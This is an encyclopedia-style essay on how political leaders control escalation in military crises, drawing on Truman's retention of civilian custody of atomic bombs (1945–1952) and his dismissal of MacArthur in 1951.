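# Civilian political control over escalation decisions in military crises

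## How political leaders control escalation, and why they want to

Civilian control of the military is the principle that political leaders, not officers, decide when a country uses force and for what ends. It is hardest to apply to decisions that could make a war larger. A president or prime minister rarely wants to choose which bridge a pilot bombs, but bombing a bridge on the border with a powerful neighbour may bring that neighbour into the war. Leaders have often insisted on making such choices themselves, even when their commanders protested that the delay would lead to the loss of aircraft or lives.

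A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense, spreads to a wider area or involves new kinds of weapons, and in doing so crosses a limit the parties regard as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gives nearly the same definition but requires only one side to regard the limit as significant. Escalation is therefore not the same as an increase in violence. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 was at least as destructive as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that August, but American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

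Strategists call escalation vertical when a belligerent uses new kinds of weapons or attacks new kinds of targets, and horizontal when the fighting spreads to new territory. The two often overlap. Bombing that moves closer and closer to an enemy capital is arguably both. A war is limited if the belligerents observe some limits of this kind, so nearly all wars are limited. Even in the Second World War, most belligerents usually respected neutral territory and held some weapons back.

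These limits exist only in people's minds, so one side may not know where the other has drawn them. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, American ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia. The planners had picked the missile because it suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in this conflict before, read it as a major escalation. Choosing it was an escalation-sensitive decision, meaning a military choice, however small, that could lead the opponent to cross a significant limit.

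Nobody on the NATO side had meant to send the Serbs that signal. RAND would class the episode as inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not see. In accidental escalation, the act itself is a mistake, such as bombing the wrong city. Governments can use threats to deter deliberate escalation, but not the inadvertent or accidental kinds, because nobody chooses those. Leaders who fear them have to control their own forces.

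### Why leaders guard these choices

Political leaders want control over escalation partly because they know more about the diplomacy than military commanders do, such as what an envoy offered last night or which ally is about to leave the coalition. An action that improves a fleet's position may ruin a negotiation that its admiral doesn't know about. Bouchard's (1988) Stanford dissertation on the US Navy, *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, describes a standing tension between the needs of bargaining and the needs of military operations.

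Leaders also answer for the result. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains that in a democracy the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. On this view, civilians should be in charge even when officers have more expertise. Scholars sometimes say that politicians whom voters can remove have a "right to be wrong" about the use of force that officers do not have. The political scientist Ron Krebs discusses the phrase in Faculti's *No Right to Be Wrong* (2023). An unelected leader faces rivals instead of voters, and a war that gets out of control gives those rivals a chance to take power.

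Leaders also have to consider how the opponent will interpret military moves. Governments in a crisis move ships and aircraft partly to send the opponent a message, and Bouchard points out that a move may look more hostile than intended, or may look like backing down. Good communications make this worse, because a modern leader could in principle direct a single ship, and the opponent may therefore mistake a collision or a stray shot for a decision made in the capital.

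### The commander knows more and may want something else

Leaders cannot fight the war themselves, so they face what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the political leader) hands a task to an agent (the commander) who knows more about the work and whose aims may differ. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, built a theory of civil-military relations on this idea in his book *Armed Servants*. He argues that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Civilians must decide how closely to watch. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that, in Feaver's theory, the harder this is to do, the less closely civilians will watch officers.

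Commanders can use their advantage in knowledge in two ways, according to *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of when American civilians defer to the military. Commanders can omit or slant information in their reports. They can also tell a leader which operations are possible, narrowing his options before he decides.

The difference in aims need not involve disloyalty. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), discuss nuclear weapons. An officer whose forces are under attack may want to use his weapons before he loses them, while a civilian might prefer to accept the loss if that keeps the war from growing. Both are doing their jobs, because the officer is responsible for his men and the ground they hold, and the civilian is responsible for the wider consequences.

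### The levers

Civilian leaders can most reliably prevent a military action by making it impossible. With nuclear weapons, they can do this by keeping custody, meaning physical possession as distinct from authority to order their use. If the military holds the weapons, coded locks achieve something similar because a crew cannot set off a locked bomb without the code. Requiring prior approval is less drastic because the unit has the means to act, but it must ask each time, and someone in the capital must be available to answer.

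Geographic limits need less attention once a leader has set them. In 1964, for example, American destroyers patrolling off North Vietnam had to stay at least eight miles from the mainland and four from any island. Such limits are often part of the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against whom units may use force without asking again. In wartime these rules can keep the fighting inside one area and prevent clashes with countries outside the war. The American peacetime rules that Bouchard describes allow force only in self-defence, but this includes firing first at an enemy who is plainly about to attack, and the commander on the spot judges whether that is the case.

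Direct communication with units lets a leader stop or redirect an operation already under way. Dismissing a commander can't undo what the commander has done, but if Feaver is right that obedience depends partly on the expectation of punishment, the prospect of dismissal influences what other commanders do.

Feaver calls the two broad styles of control assertive and delegative. Under assertive control, civilians supervise the military closely, require prior approval and use physical restrictions. Under delegative control, they set aims and limits and leave execution to the military. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, stresses that these are the ends of a spectrum and that real arrangements lie somewhere between them.

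The trade-off between assertive and delegative control is clearest with nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order, even after a surprise attack has killed half the government, and never to go off without it. These aims conflict because each lock that guards against unauthorised use may also fail and block a real order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third demand, since a weapon could be quite safe from accident and still be in the hands of generals. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes the two systems by what happens if the capital stops communicating. The weapons stay unusable under an assertive system, while under a delegative one whoever holds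 them can fire.

Narang later complained that the two labels had led analysts to sort countries into two categories. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that all nuclear states hand over the ability to use the weapons at some point, and that the useful question is when. Leaders may do it because they fear a first strike on the capital, or to make a threat believable by giving up their freedom to choose later (a commitment device).

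It is less clear why some countries delegate more than others. Feaver expected that governments with firm control of their officers would be the ones that could safely delegate. Arceneaux tested this against India and Pakistan and found the reverse. The more the military had intervened in politics, the more it had secured procedures that let it act quickly. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and because generals have ruled Pakistan for long periods, it is not obvious that civilians did the delegating there.

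### Direct and indirect control

Bouchard distinguishes direct control, in which superiors take part in the decision as events unfold, from indirect control, in which they issue guidance beforehand and the commander decides within it. Accounts of crises tend to focus on leaders giving orders by telephone, which he argues leaves out most of what happens.

The strict form of direct control is positive control, under which a unit acts only when told to. The milder form is control by negation, under which a unit goes ahead unless a superior forbids it. Under delegated control, the commander decides, either while his superiors watch or alone, perhaps with no link to them. The less direct control superiors have, the more depends on written guidance, for which Bouchard lists five instruments.

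| Instrument | What it settles in advance | How it can surprise a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | How ready forces must be, on a scale of five levels | A higher level can start military activity of which the president is unaware |
| Standing orders | Routine operating procedures, written in peacetime | Commanders apply them to events that nobody foresaw |
| Mission orders | The objective, forces, commander and time frame of one operation, and which decisions he must refer upwards | Vague wording leaves him guessing what the leader wants |
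| Contingency plans | A whole operation, prepared for an imagined crisis | Leaders may order the plan without knowing its details |
| Rules of engagement | When forces may fire | A commander may mistake a show of force for an attack |

A leader who wants tighter control in a crisis can either take over decisions himself or rewrite the guidance in more detail. Taking over works only while the operation is small. In a larger operation, the people at the top get more information than they can handle, and they focus on a few parts that may not be the dangerous ones. Detailed guidance avoids this overload, but too much detail leaves the commander unable to adapt when the situation changes.

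Bouchard examined American naval operations in four crises: the Taiwan Strait in 1958, Cuba in 1962, and the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In all four, leaders used direct control selectively and relied heavily on standing guidance, which they did not always revise to fit the crisis. They rarely had direct control over encounters between opposing forces. Bouchard explains this by arguing that a crisis runs on three levels at once, between national leaders, between major commands and between the forces on the scene, and that each level reacts to its counterpart on the other side. He calls the levels "decoupled" when commanders' decisions differ from those the leaders would have made.

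Bouchard found that when military forces depart from their leaders' intentions, the cause is more often what he calls an unanticipated authorised action than an accident, which is infrequent, or deliberate disobedience, which is exceedingly rare. In an unanticipated authorised action, a commander does something that his orders permit, but the leaders who approved those orders had not realised that they permitted it. Civilian control therefore requires more than keeping generals obedient, because even a perfectly obedient force can do things that no leader wanted.

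His evidence is limited because it comes from the US Navy, which gives its captains more freedom than the other American services give their officers, and because none of the four crises ended in war between the United States and its main opponent. It shows that leaders lose track of events at sea quite often, but it cannot show how often that would lead to war.

### How far should leaders reach down?

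In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for limiting political interference in military operations. He distinguished subjective control, in which civilians keep the military in check by drawing it into their own politics, from objective control, in which they set the goals but let officers decide how to reach them, and expect political neutrality in return. His best argument is that officers who run their own profession have little reason to meddle in politics and will carry out the lawful orders of any government. If politicians direct the battles, he argued, the army fights worse and its generals eventually become political.

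In *Supreme Command* (2002), the historian of strategy Eliot Cohen studied four wartime leaders (Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion) who questioned their generals relentlessly and sometimes overruled them. He called the proper relation between civilians and generals an "unequal dialogue" in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. His main reason is that no reliable line separates policy from execution. A tactical detail may determine the political meaning of a whole campaign, and nobody can list such details in advance.

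Huntington's division of labour seems sensible for most of what an army does, and the overload that Bouchard describes supports it. On escalation, Cohen's argument is stronger. Using Tomahawks in Bosnia was purely a matter of execution by Huntington's standard, but the Tomahawks were what the Serbs noticed. The Ashbrook Center quotes a historical objection to Huntington as well, that by many of his own measures American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War, though he had thought it crucial to winning it.

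Neither doctrine tells a leader what he can get away with. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, tried both on President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq. Bush's key commanders advised against it, so a president who deferred to them would not have sent the troops. One who simply overrode them might have set off a revolt of the generals and lost the political support that the policy needed. Bush steered between the two, and Feaver thinks that this worked better than either doctrine would have. (Feaver had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, so he is not a detached judge.)

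Political leaders may often defer to generals because overruling them is politically damaging. *Principals with Agency* compares American decisions on special forces, cyber operations and nuclear policy. The military had a near monopoly of expertise on special forces. On the other two subjects, presidents had plenty of advice from elsewhere and the military's preference still prevailed, which suggests that civilians defer by choice rather than out of ignorance. The study's preferred explanation is that opposing military advice hurts leaders politically, but its cases rule out only a lack of other information. These were also slow disputes over policy and organisation, and a leader who fears a wider war has stronger reasons to overrule a general than one who wants a smaller arsenal.

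## Truman and the custody of atomic weapons, 1945 to 1952

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This rule began with an order President Harry Truman gave the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and Congress never made it law. For years the rule depended mainly on civilians storing the bombs.

Truman had little to do with the orders for the first two atomic attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote the strike order of 25 July 1945, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it. Truman agreed verbally and signed nothing. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August Groves reported that he could have another bomb ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, answered that it was "not to be released upon Japan without express authority from the President". Truman told his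 cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* traces presidential control to Truman's order of 10 August 1945 rather than to the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Until then, the bombing would continue unless the president stopped it, which Bouchard calls control by negation. Afterwards, it could resume only if he ordered it, which Bouchard calls positive control.

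The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five civilians. It let the president order the AEC to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought the country's defence required. The act did not specify who could order an attack, but the military could not get the weapons without the president's order, so he controlled their use.

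### The meeting of 21 July 1948

The military asked for some of the bombs as early as December 1946. It pressed much harder in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the start of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. On 21 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, formally asked Truman for custody of the whole stockpile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the civilian secretaries of the army, navy and air force supported the request.

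Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before they used it in combat. He also argued that the military could store the bombs closer to where it would need them, and that its experience would help the designers. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, thought the military lacked the expertise to look after such complicated devices, but he told Truman that the real issue was broad policy, which only the president could settle.

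Forrestal and Lilienthal both recorded the meeting in their diaries. Forrestal's short, dry entry, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), summarises the two cases and notes that Truman said the responsibility for using the bomb was his and he proposed to keep it. Lilienthal's much longer account, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), describes a worn, grim president and a poor performance by the military side. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

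The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, quotes more of Lilienthal's diary. Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. Truman replied that he didn't think they should use it unless they absolutely had to. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. He added that it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

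Truman turned the request down two days later. In a public statement on 24 July, he called custody of atomic weapons one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948).

### Authority by directive

Having custody of atomic weapons did not determine who would order their use. In May 1948 Royall had asked for a ruling, suggesting that the Joint Chiefs might use the weapons on their own initiative or that the decision might belong to the president. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

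In September 1948, the National Security Council paper NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, directed the military to plan for atomic war but left the decision to use the weapons to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". It deliberately left open whether or when he would use them. NSC-30 argued that nobody could predict the circumstances of a future war, and that any hint of hesitation might tempt the Soviet Union to attack. According to Wellerstein, it was the first official document to give the president sole authority over the use of atomic weapons, although Truman approved it only tacitly.

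The president still faced pressure despite his sole authority. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (1948), George Allen supported NSC-30 but warned that public opinion might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid.

On 30 November 1950, after Truman's remarks at a press conference about using the bomb in Korea had caused alarm, the White House issued a clarification stating that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". No such law existed. *President and the Bomb* suggests that the drafters stretched what the 1946 act said about custody. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) quoted the statement and repeated the claim in its own words, but for a surprise attack it relied on the president's constitutional powers as commander-in-chief.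 Officials were looking for a legal basis for a practice that Truman had already established.

Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs had reopened the custody question. They argued that dividing responsibility for the stockpile harmed the country, and that they should decide, subject to the president's authority, where, how and in what numbers to use the weapons. In *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Gordon Dean (1952) replied that they had offered no evidence of harm, and that the president might want to restrict when and where the military used the weapons. But Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, conceded that the military could now look after the bombs, which left only policy reasons for keeping them in civilian hands.

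On 10 September 1952 Truman approved a compromise, *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, which James Lay (1952) circulated to the departments. It gave the Department of Defense custody of the weapons abroad and of as many at home as readiness required. It also set out a chain of command in which the president would give permission to use the weapons to the secretary of defense, with any conditions he chose. The secretary gained no veto. The military could therefore hold a bomb without any right to use it. Truman made little use of the arrangement. The nine complete bombs he had transferred in April 1951 were still the only ones in military hands when he left office.

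### What possession prevented and what it cost

Custody gave Truman a practical veto over the use of early atomic bombs because the nuclear core was a separate capsule that a crew had to insert before use. He could send the bulky non-nuclear parts abroad and keep the capsules in the United States. By the end of July 1950, a month into the Korean War, 89 sets of non-nuclear parts were in Britain, and aircraft would bring the capsules if he gave the order.

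The AEC could not have held the weapons by force. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reports that the AEC had eleven employees at one storage site alongside about 500 military personnel, who did most of the work and provided the guards. By March 1951 the AEC's own chairman was calling its custody an empty concept. This was an exaggeration, because an officer who wanted a bomb without a presidential order would have had to defy the civilian custodians openly. No commander could therefore start an atomic war through haste or a misread instruction.

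It is harder to say how much civilian custody reduced readiness. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, an official study from 1975, reports that General George Kenney, who led Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, warned in 1948 that it would take up to five days for a single aircraft to take off with a bomb and up to thirty for a full bomber group to attack. Most of that delay had other causes. The country had two bomb-assembly teams, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. Custody contributed indirectly, because the secrecy that came with it kept crews from training. Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) notes that airmen needed a full FBI investigation before they could even look at a bomb casing.

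Once the military had trained enough people, the remaining dispute was over communications. In 1953 the AEC estimated that a presidential order would reach a storage plant in twelve minutes. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that this assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays, which supported his objection.

Sole authority also created a problem for planners, who did not know whether the president would release the weapons at all. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that this uncertainty forced them to prepare for four different kinds of war, at great expense.

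### Why Truman refused

President and the Bomb attributes Truman's policy to a deep fear that the military would use the bomb unwisely. His remark that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" fits this reading, but the record comes from Lilienthal, who was fighting to keep the bombs and thought the officers far too keen on them. Forrestal is a better witness because he wanted the military to have them. Wainstein cites Forrestal's record of Truman saying, six days before the meeting, that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one.

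Forrestal also recorded that Truman told him privately that the refusal had to do with the coming presidential election, and that they could look at the question again afterwards. The election may explain why Truman wanted no change that summer, but it cannot explain the policy, which he kept after winning. In April 1949 he told the AEC's scientific advisers that he had decided the matter and that the decision would stand for as long as he had anything to do with it.

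Truman's formal letter to Forrestal gave practical reasons, including the close link between custody and weapons research. These reasons had some force in 1948, but by 1950 the military had about 1,500 people trained to maintain the weapons, and Truman still kept the nuclear capsules in civilian custody.

Rivalry between the services probably strengthened Truman's resolve to keep atomic weapons in civilian custody. In May 1948 he had called in the Joint Chiefs and handed each a written reprimand. His budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that giving the bomb to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services was a terrible prospect, though Truman may not have shared Webb's view.

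The evidence supports a narrower version of the distrust claim. Truman feared that his generals would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon and use it when it was militarily convenient, which he found unacceptable because he was horrified by what it had done in Japan. He does not seem to have feared that they would disobey him. The leaders on the military side were not all eager to use the bomb. Royall, who complained about the wasted money in July, had said in March that the thought of using atomic bombs disturbed him greatly. Truman had not ruled out using them. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that he would make it if necessary.

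### How possession stopped working

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, kept the rule that only the president could authorise use, but he gradually gave the military the weapons. Wainstein gives these figures:

| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
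| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons.

Eisenhower had first tried to keep the largest weapons under civilian control. From 1955, AEC custodians guarded every bomb above 600 kilotons (about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb), even on military bases and ships. The services found this unworkable. A bomber that fled its base during an alert had to leave the capsule behind and land again before it could attack, and the presence of a civilian custodian on a ship might reveal what it carried. In 1957 the AEC began using military officers as its custodians wherever the services had the weapons, which made civilian possession little more than a legal formality. Eisenhower ended that formal possession in 1959.

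By then manufacturers were producing sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material was a permanent part of the bomb, so there was no longer a separate capsule for civilians to keep. Wellerstein cautions that technology is not the whole explanation, because designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority. The Soviet Union now had its own atomic bombs, which made speed seem essential, and later AEC commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had.

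Eisenhower also delegated some authority to use the weapons. In April 1956, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), he approved their use in advance for the air defence of the United States. He also allowed senior commanders to declare a defence emergency, after which the AEC would automatically hand over its remaining finished weapons. In 1957 he extended predelegation, letting field commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without his explicit approval. These instructions, the source of the phrase about urgency in the title of Feaver and Geers's study, applied when there was no time for a specific presidential decision. The authority still legally came from the president, but an officer would judge whether the circumstances the president had described in advance had arrived. Truman had wanted to keep that judgement for himself. Later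 presidents narrowed these permissions.

Officials wanted to withhold a smaller part than the nuclear capsule. With some weapons assigned to NATO allies, American custodians kept the arming plug, without which the warhead could not explode. This was too slow for missiles that had to launch within minutes. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. A unit could now guard a weapon and load it on an aircraft while higher authority held the code. Like withholding the capsule, the lock kept a unit from using the weapon on its own, but it caused much less delay because a code can travel by radio while a capsule needs an aircraft. The locks also revived the always/never dilemma, the difficulty of ensuring that weapons always work when ordered and never otherwise. Partly for that reason, the navy kept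 such locks off its submarine-launched missiles throughout the Cold War.

Today the armed forces hold the weapons, and only the president, or a successor if the president is dead or incapacitated, can authorise their use. Presidents may consult whomever they like but need nobody's consent. The secretary of defense does not have to agree, though many people believe otherwise. An officer might refuse to carry out an order, but the system gives nobody a formal veto. Defenders of the arrangement now usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

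## Truman's dismissal of MacArthur, 1951

On 11 April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces in the Korean War. The two men had disagreed for months about whether to extend the war into China, and MacArthur had taken his case to the press and to the Republican opposition in Congress. The public did not know that in the same week Truman had sent atomic bombs to the western Pacific and approved a plan to bomb air bases in China if UN forces suffered a major attack from outside Korea.

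### The dispute over widening the war

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States intervened under the UN flag. Schnabel (1972) notes in *Policy and Direction*, the US Army's official history, that Washington kept unusually close control of operations. Top officials took up routine matters that a theatre commander would have settled in the Second World War. They did so partly because American forces were scarce and partly because a miscalculation might bring full-scale war with the Soviet Union or China.

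They relaxed this control in the autumn of 1950. In September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, and routed it. Truman then ordered him into North Korea and left most further decisions to him. The army historian Pearlman, in *Truman and MacArthur* (2006), calls this a "de facto abdication by the president". When the two men met on Wake Island in October, MacArthur said there was very little chance that China would intervene, and Truman did not question this. In late November Chinese armies attacked and drove the UN forces out of North Korea.

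MacArthur now wanted to attack China itself by bombing its bases in Manchuria, across the Yalu River from Korea, and blockading its coast. He also wanted to use the troops of Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader whom the Communists had driven from the mainland to Formosa (now Taiwan). He argued that the Chinese could gather men and supplies beyond the Yalu in complete safety. In February 1951 he told Washington that unless he could strike there, his ground forces could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea. He also argued that killing Chinese soldiers in Korea would never end the war while China's power to make war remained intact.

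The administration feared that attacks on China would bring in the Soviet Union, alienate America's allies and weaken the defence of Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff shared some of these fears. Their official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998), describes a meeting with the State Department on 13 February at which retaliation against China came up. General Omar Bradley, the chiefs' chairman, and General Lawton Collins, the head of the army, thought the risk of Soviet intervention "excessive".

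The restrictions also covered some targets inside North Korea. On 15 February MacArthur asked to bomb Rashin, a port and rail centre near the Soviet border. The army's operations chief favoured the request. George Marshall, now secretary of defense, and his deputy saw no use in taking it to the president because the State Department was opposed, so the chiefs refused and told MacArthur that "higher governmental levels" had decided. They also refused to let him bomb the power stations on the Yalu, reminding him that he had described them as mostly inactive. At least in the case of Rashin, Truman's subordinates imposed the limit without asking him, because they expected him to refuse.

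### From the December order to the letter

On 1 December 1950 a magazine asked MacArthur whether the ban on attacking Chinese bases hampered him. He called it "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history" and sent the transcript to a news agency. Truman responded by ordering officials and commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with the State Department and those on military policy with the Defense Department. The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed the order on to MacArthur on 6 December.

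Pearlman shows that this so-called gag order was weaker than its name suggests. The White House sent it to every major command and the whole cabinet to avoid singling out MacArthur. It requested advance copies of speeches for the president's information, without mentioning his approval. Two days later the Pentagon added that the order was not meant to stop officers from speaking on suitable occasions. MacArthur kept quiet until February, then criticised the strategy in public again, and Truman did nothing. On Feaver's theory of obedience, Truman had given MacArthur little reason to stop.

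By late March UN forces had fought back to roughly the 38th parallel, the pre-war border, and Truman prepared to announce that the UN was ready to discuss a settlement. The chiefs told MacArthur about this on 20 March. Four days later he issued his own statement, saying that China would risk "imminent military collapse" if the UN gave up its "tolerant effort" to keep the war inside Korea. Truman's draft had implied that a settlement could lead to talks on other regional problems, which meant Formosa. MacArthur said that Formosa must be left out of any settlement. Truman dropped his announcement because Beijing would no longer believe it, and merely had the chiefs remind MacArthur of the December order.

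MacArthur had also written privately to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, who wanted Chiang's troops to open a second front in China. In the letter, *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Joseph Martin* (1951), he warned that if Asia fell to communism, Europe would inevitably follow. "There is no substitute for victory," he wrote. Martin read the letter to the House on 5 April. In the same speech, he accused the administration of not trying to win and called for a Republican landslide at the next election.

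Truman later maintained that he decided to dismiss MacArthur because of the general's ultimatum of 24 March. Pearlman calls this a myth, because Truman excused the ultimatum at the time and his diary mentions no such decision until after Martin's speech. In the entry for 6 April, published by the Truman Library (1951), he wrote "This looks like the last straw" and "Rank insubordination". The White House leaked a more dramatic version to Time, in which Truman read MacArthur's letter, flushed with anger and immediately decided to fire him. Roger Tubby, the press aide who brought Truman the report, remembered the president brushing it aside at first and reading it carefully only after Tubby said that MacArthur ought to be fired.

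Pearlman argues that the letter mattered because MacArthur had now openly joined the opposition party. This explains the timing of the dismissal better than Truman's own account does. MacArthur's earlier ultimatum had done more harm to Truman's policy, but Truman had responded to it with only a reminder.

### Nine bombs for Guam

Truman decided to dismiss MacArthur while making his most serious preparations of the Korean War for a wider conflict. In *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, Dingman (1988) reconstructed these preparations from participants' diaries and papers. At the start of April, Washington had signs that the Soviet Union had moved three divisions into Manchuria and positioned other forces to attack Japan. The Chinese seemed to be preparing a large ground offensive. On 4 April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave preliminary approval to a paper urging immediate preparation for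 air and naval action against China.

On the morning of Friday 6 April, Bradley brought Truman the latest reports and a request from the chiefs. They wanted him to authorize MacArthur to strike air bases in Manchuria and Shantung, a Chinese province across the Yellow Sea from Korea, if a major attack on UN forces came from outside the peninsula. Truman also met Bradley, Marshall, Dean Acheson (the secretary of state) and his adviser Averell Harriman that day to discuss what to do about MacArthur.

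In the afternoon Truman called in Gordon Dean, whose Atomic Energy Commission still held every complete atomic bomb. Truman told him that enemy aircraft stood wingtip to wingtip on Manchurian airfields and that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok. He had decided to send bombers and complete atomic weapons across the Pacific. He said he was not giving the air force permission to drop them and did not want them wasted on indecisive targets in Korea. Before any decision to use them, he would consult a special committee of the National Security Council, which included Dean. Dean then arranged the transfer of nine bombs.

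In the summer of 1950, Truman sent ten atomic-capable bombers to Guam but kept the nuclear cores in the United States. In 1951, he sent bombers again, this time with the cores. Civilian custody could no longer prevent an unauthorised attack, so Truman had to rely on the rule that only he could order the use of nuclear weapons.

The same day, Bradley read the draft order on retaliation to the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, and to Lord Tedder, the head of the British military mission. According to the State Department official Nitze, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Nitze)*, Franks said that his government would expect ministers to make such a decision. Britain also considered it very important that the final decision be made in Washington. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the US Navy, stressed the need for speed. Tedder, an airman, said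 that the effects of an air attack often look much worse at the time than they turn out to be.

By the time a bomber wing received orders on Saturday to collect the atomic bombs, the sense of emergency was already fading. The air force told the bombers to wait on Guam instead of flying on to Okinawa, and the officer who would have led the strikes stayed at his headquarters in Nebraska instead of going to Tokyo. Truman and Acheson had approved the order on retaliation, but Bradley did not send it to MacArthur.

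The chiefs met on Sunday afternoon and talked about MacArthur for nearly two hours. Then each told Marshall that, from a military point of view, the general should go. Bradley reported this to Truman on Monday, Marshall, Acheson and Harriman agreed, and Truman announced that he would dismiss MacArthur. (Truman's diary has all four advisers unanimously recommending dismissal on Saturday. Schnabel and Watson write that they advised him to wait over the weekend, which is more plausible because Marshall was still asking the chiefs for their opinions on Sunday.)

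Dingman argues that sending the bombs was essential to winning the chiefs' support. They had been reluctant to remove MacArthur, and the deployment showed them that Truman objected to the general's public statements rather than to the strategic ideas behind them. Bradley also used the deployment to argue to his colleagues that Washington had to trust its commander completely if atomic operations might be coming.

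Dingman is inferring a motive here. The inference has some support, because Truman's account to Dean was more alarming than the intelligence. MacArthur's own staff thought the build-up ominous but saw no clear sign of an imminent attack, and the CIA's daily summaries for the president did not mention it. But when Bradley later recorded the chiefs' reasons, he listed their loss of confidence in MacArthur and their belief in civilian control, and did not mention the bombs. The deployment probably made the decision easier for them, but they had enough reasons without it.

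### Who could be trusted with a conditional order

Under the plan that Bradley described to the British, the chiefs would hold the order until they had determined that the attack it described had really happened, so MacArthur would have had no standing permission to bomb China. The chiefs still hid the plan from him, although a commander would normally need to know of such an order to prepare for it.

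Bradley explained a few weeks later that it had been difficult to let MacArthur do some desirable planning because the chiefs feared that he "might make a premature decision in carrying it out". Schnabel and Watson give the order on retaliation as an example. As with Eisenhower's later predelegation, much depended on who would judge whether the condition had been met, and as Tedder had pointed out, an air raid is easy to misjudge. MacArthur already believed that the United States should be bombing Manchuria, so even without being disloyal he could have judged an attack to be major when Bradley would have considered it minor.

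Bradley found little evidence that MacArthur had ever failed to carry out a direct order. When MacArthur disliked his orders, he appealed to the public, sometimes revealing what the Joint Chiefs had decided not to do. The chiefs were judging how he would use discretion if he were given it.

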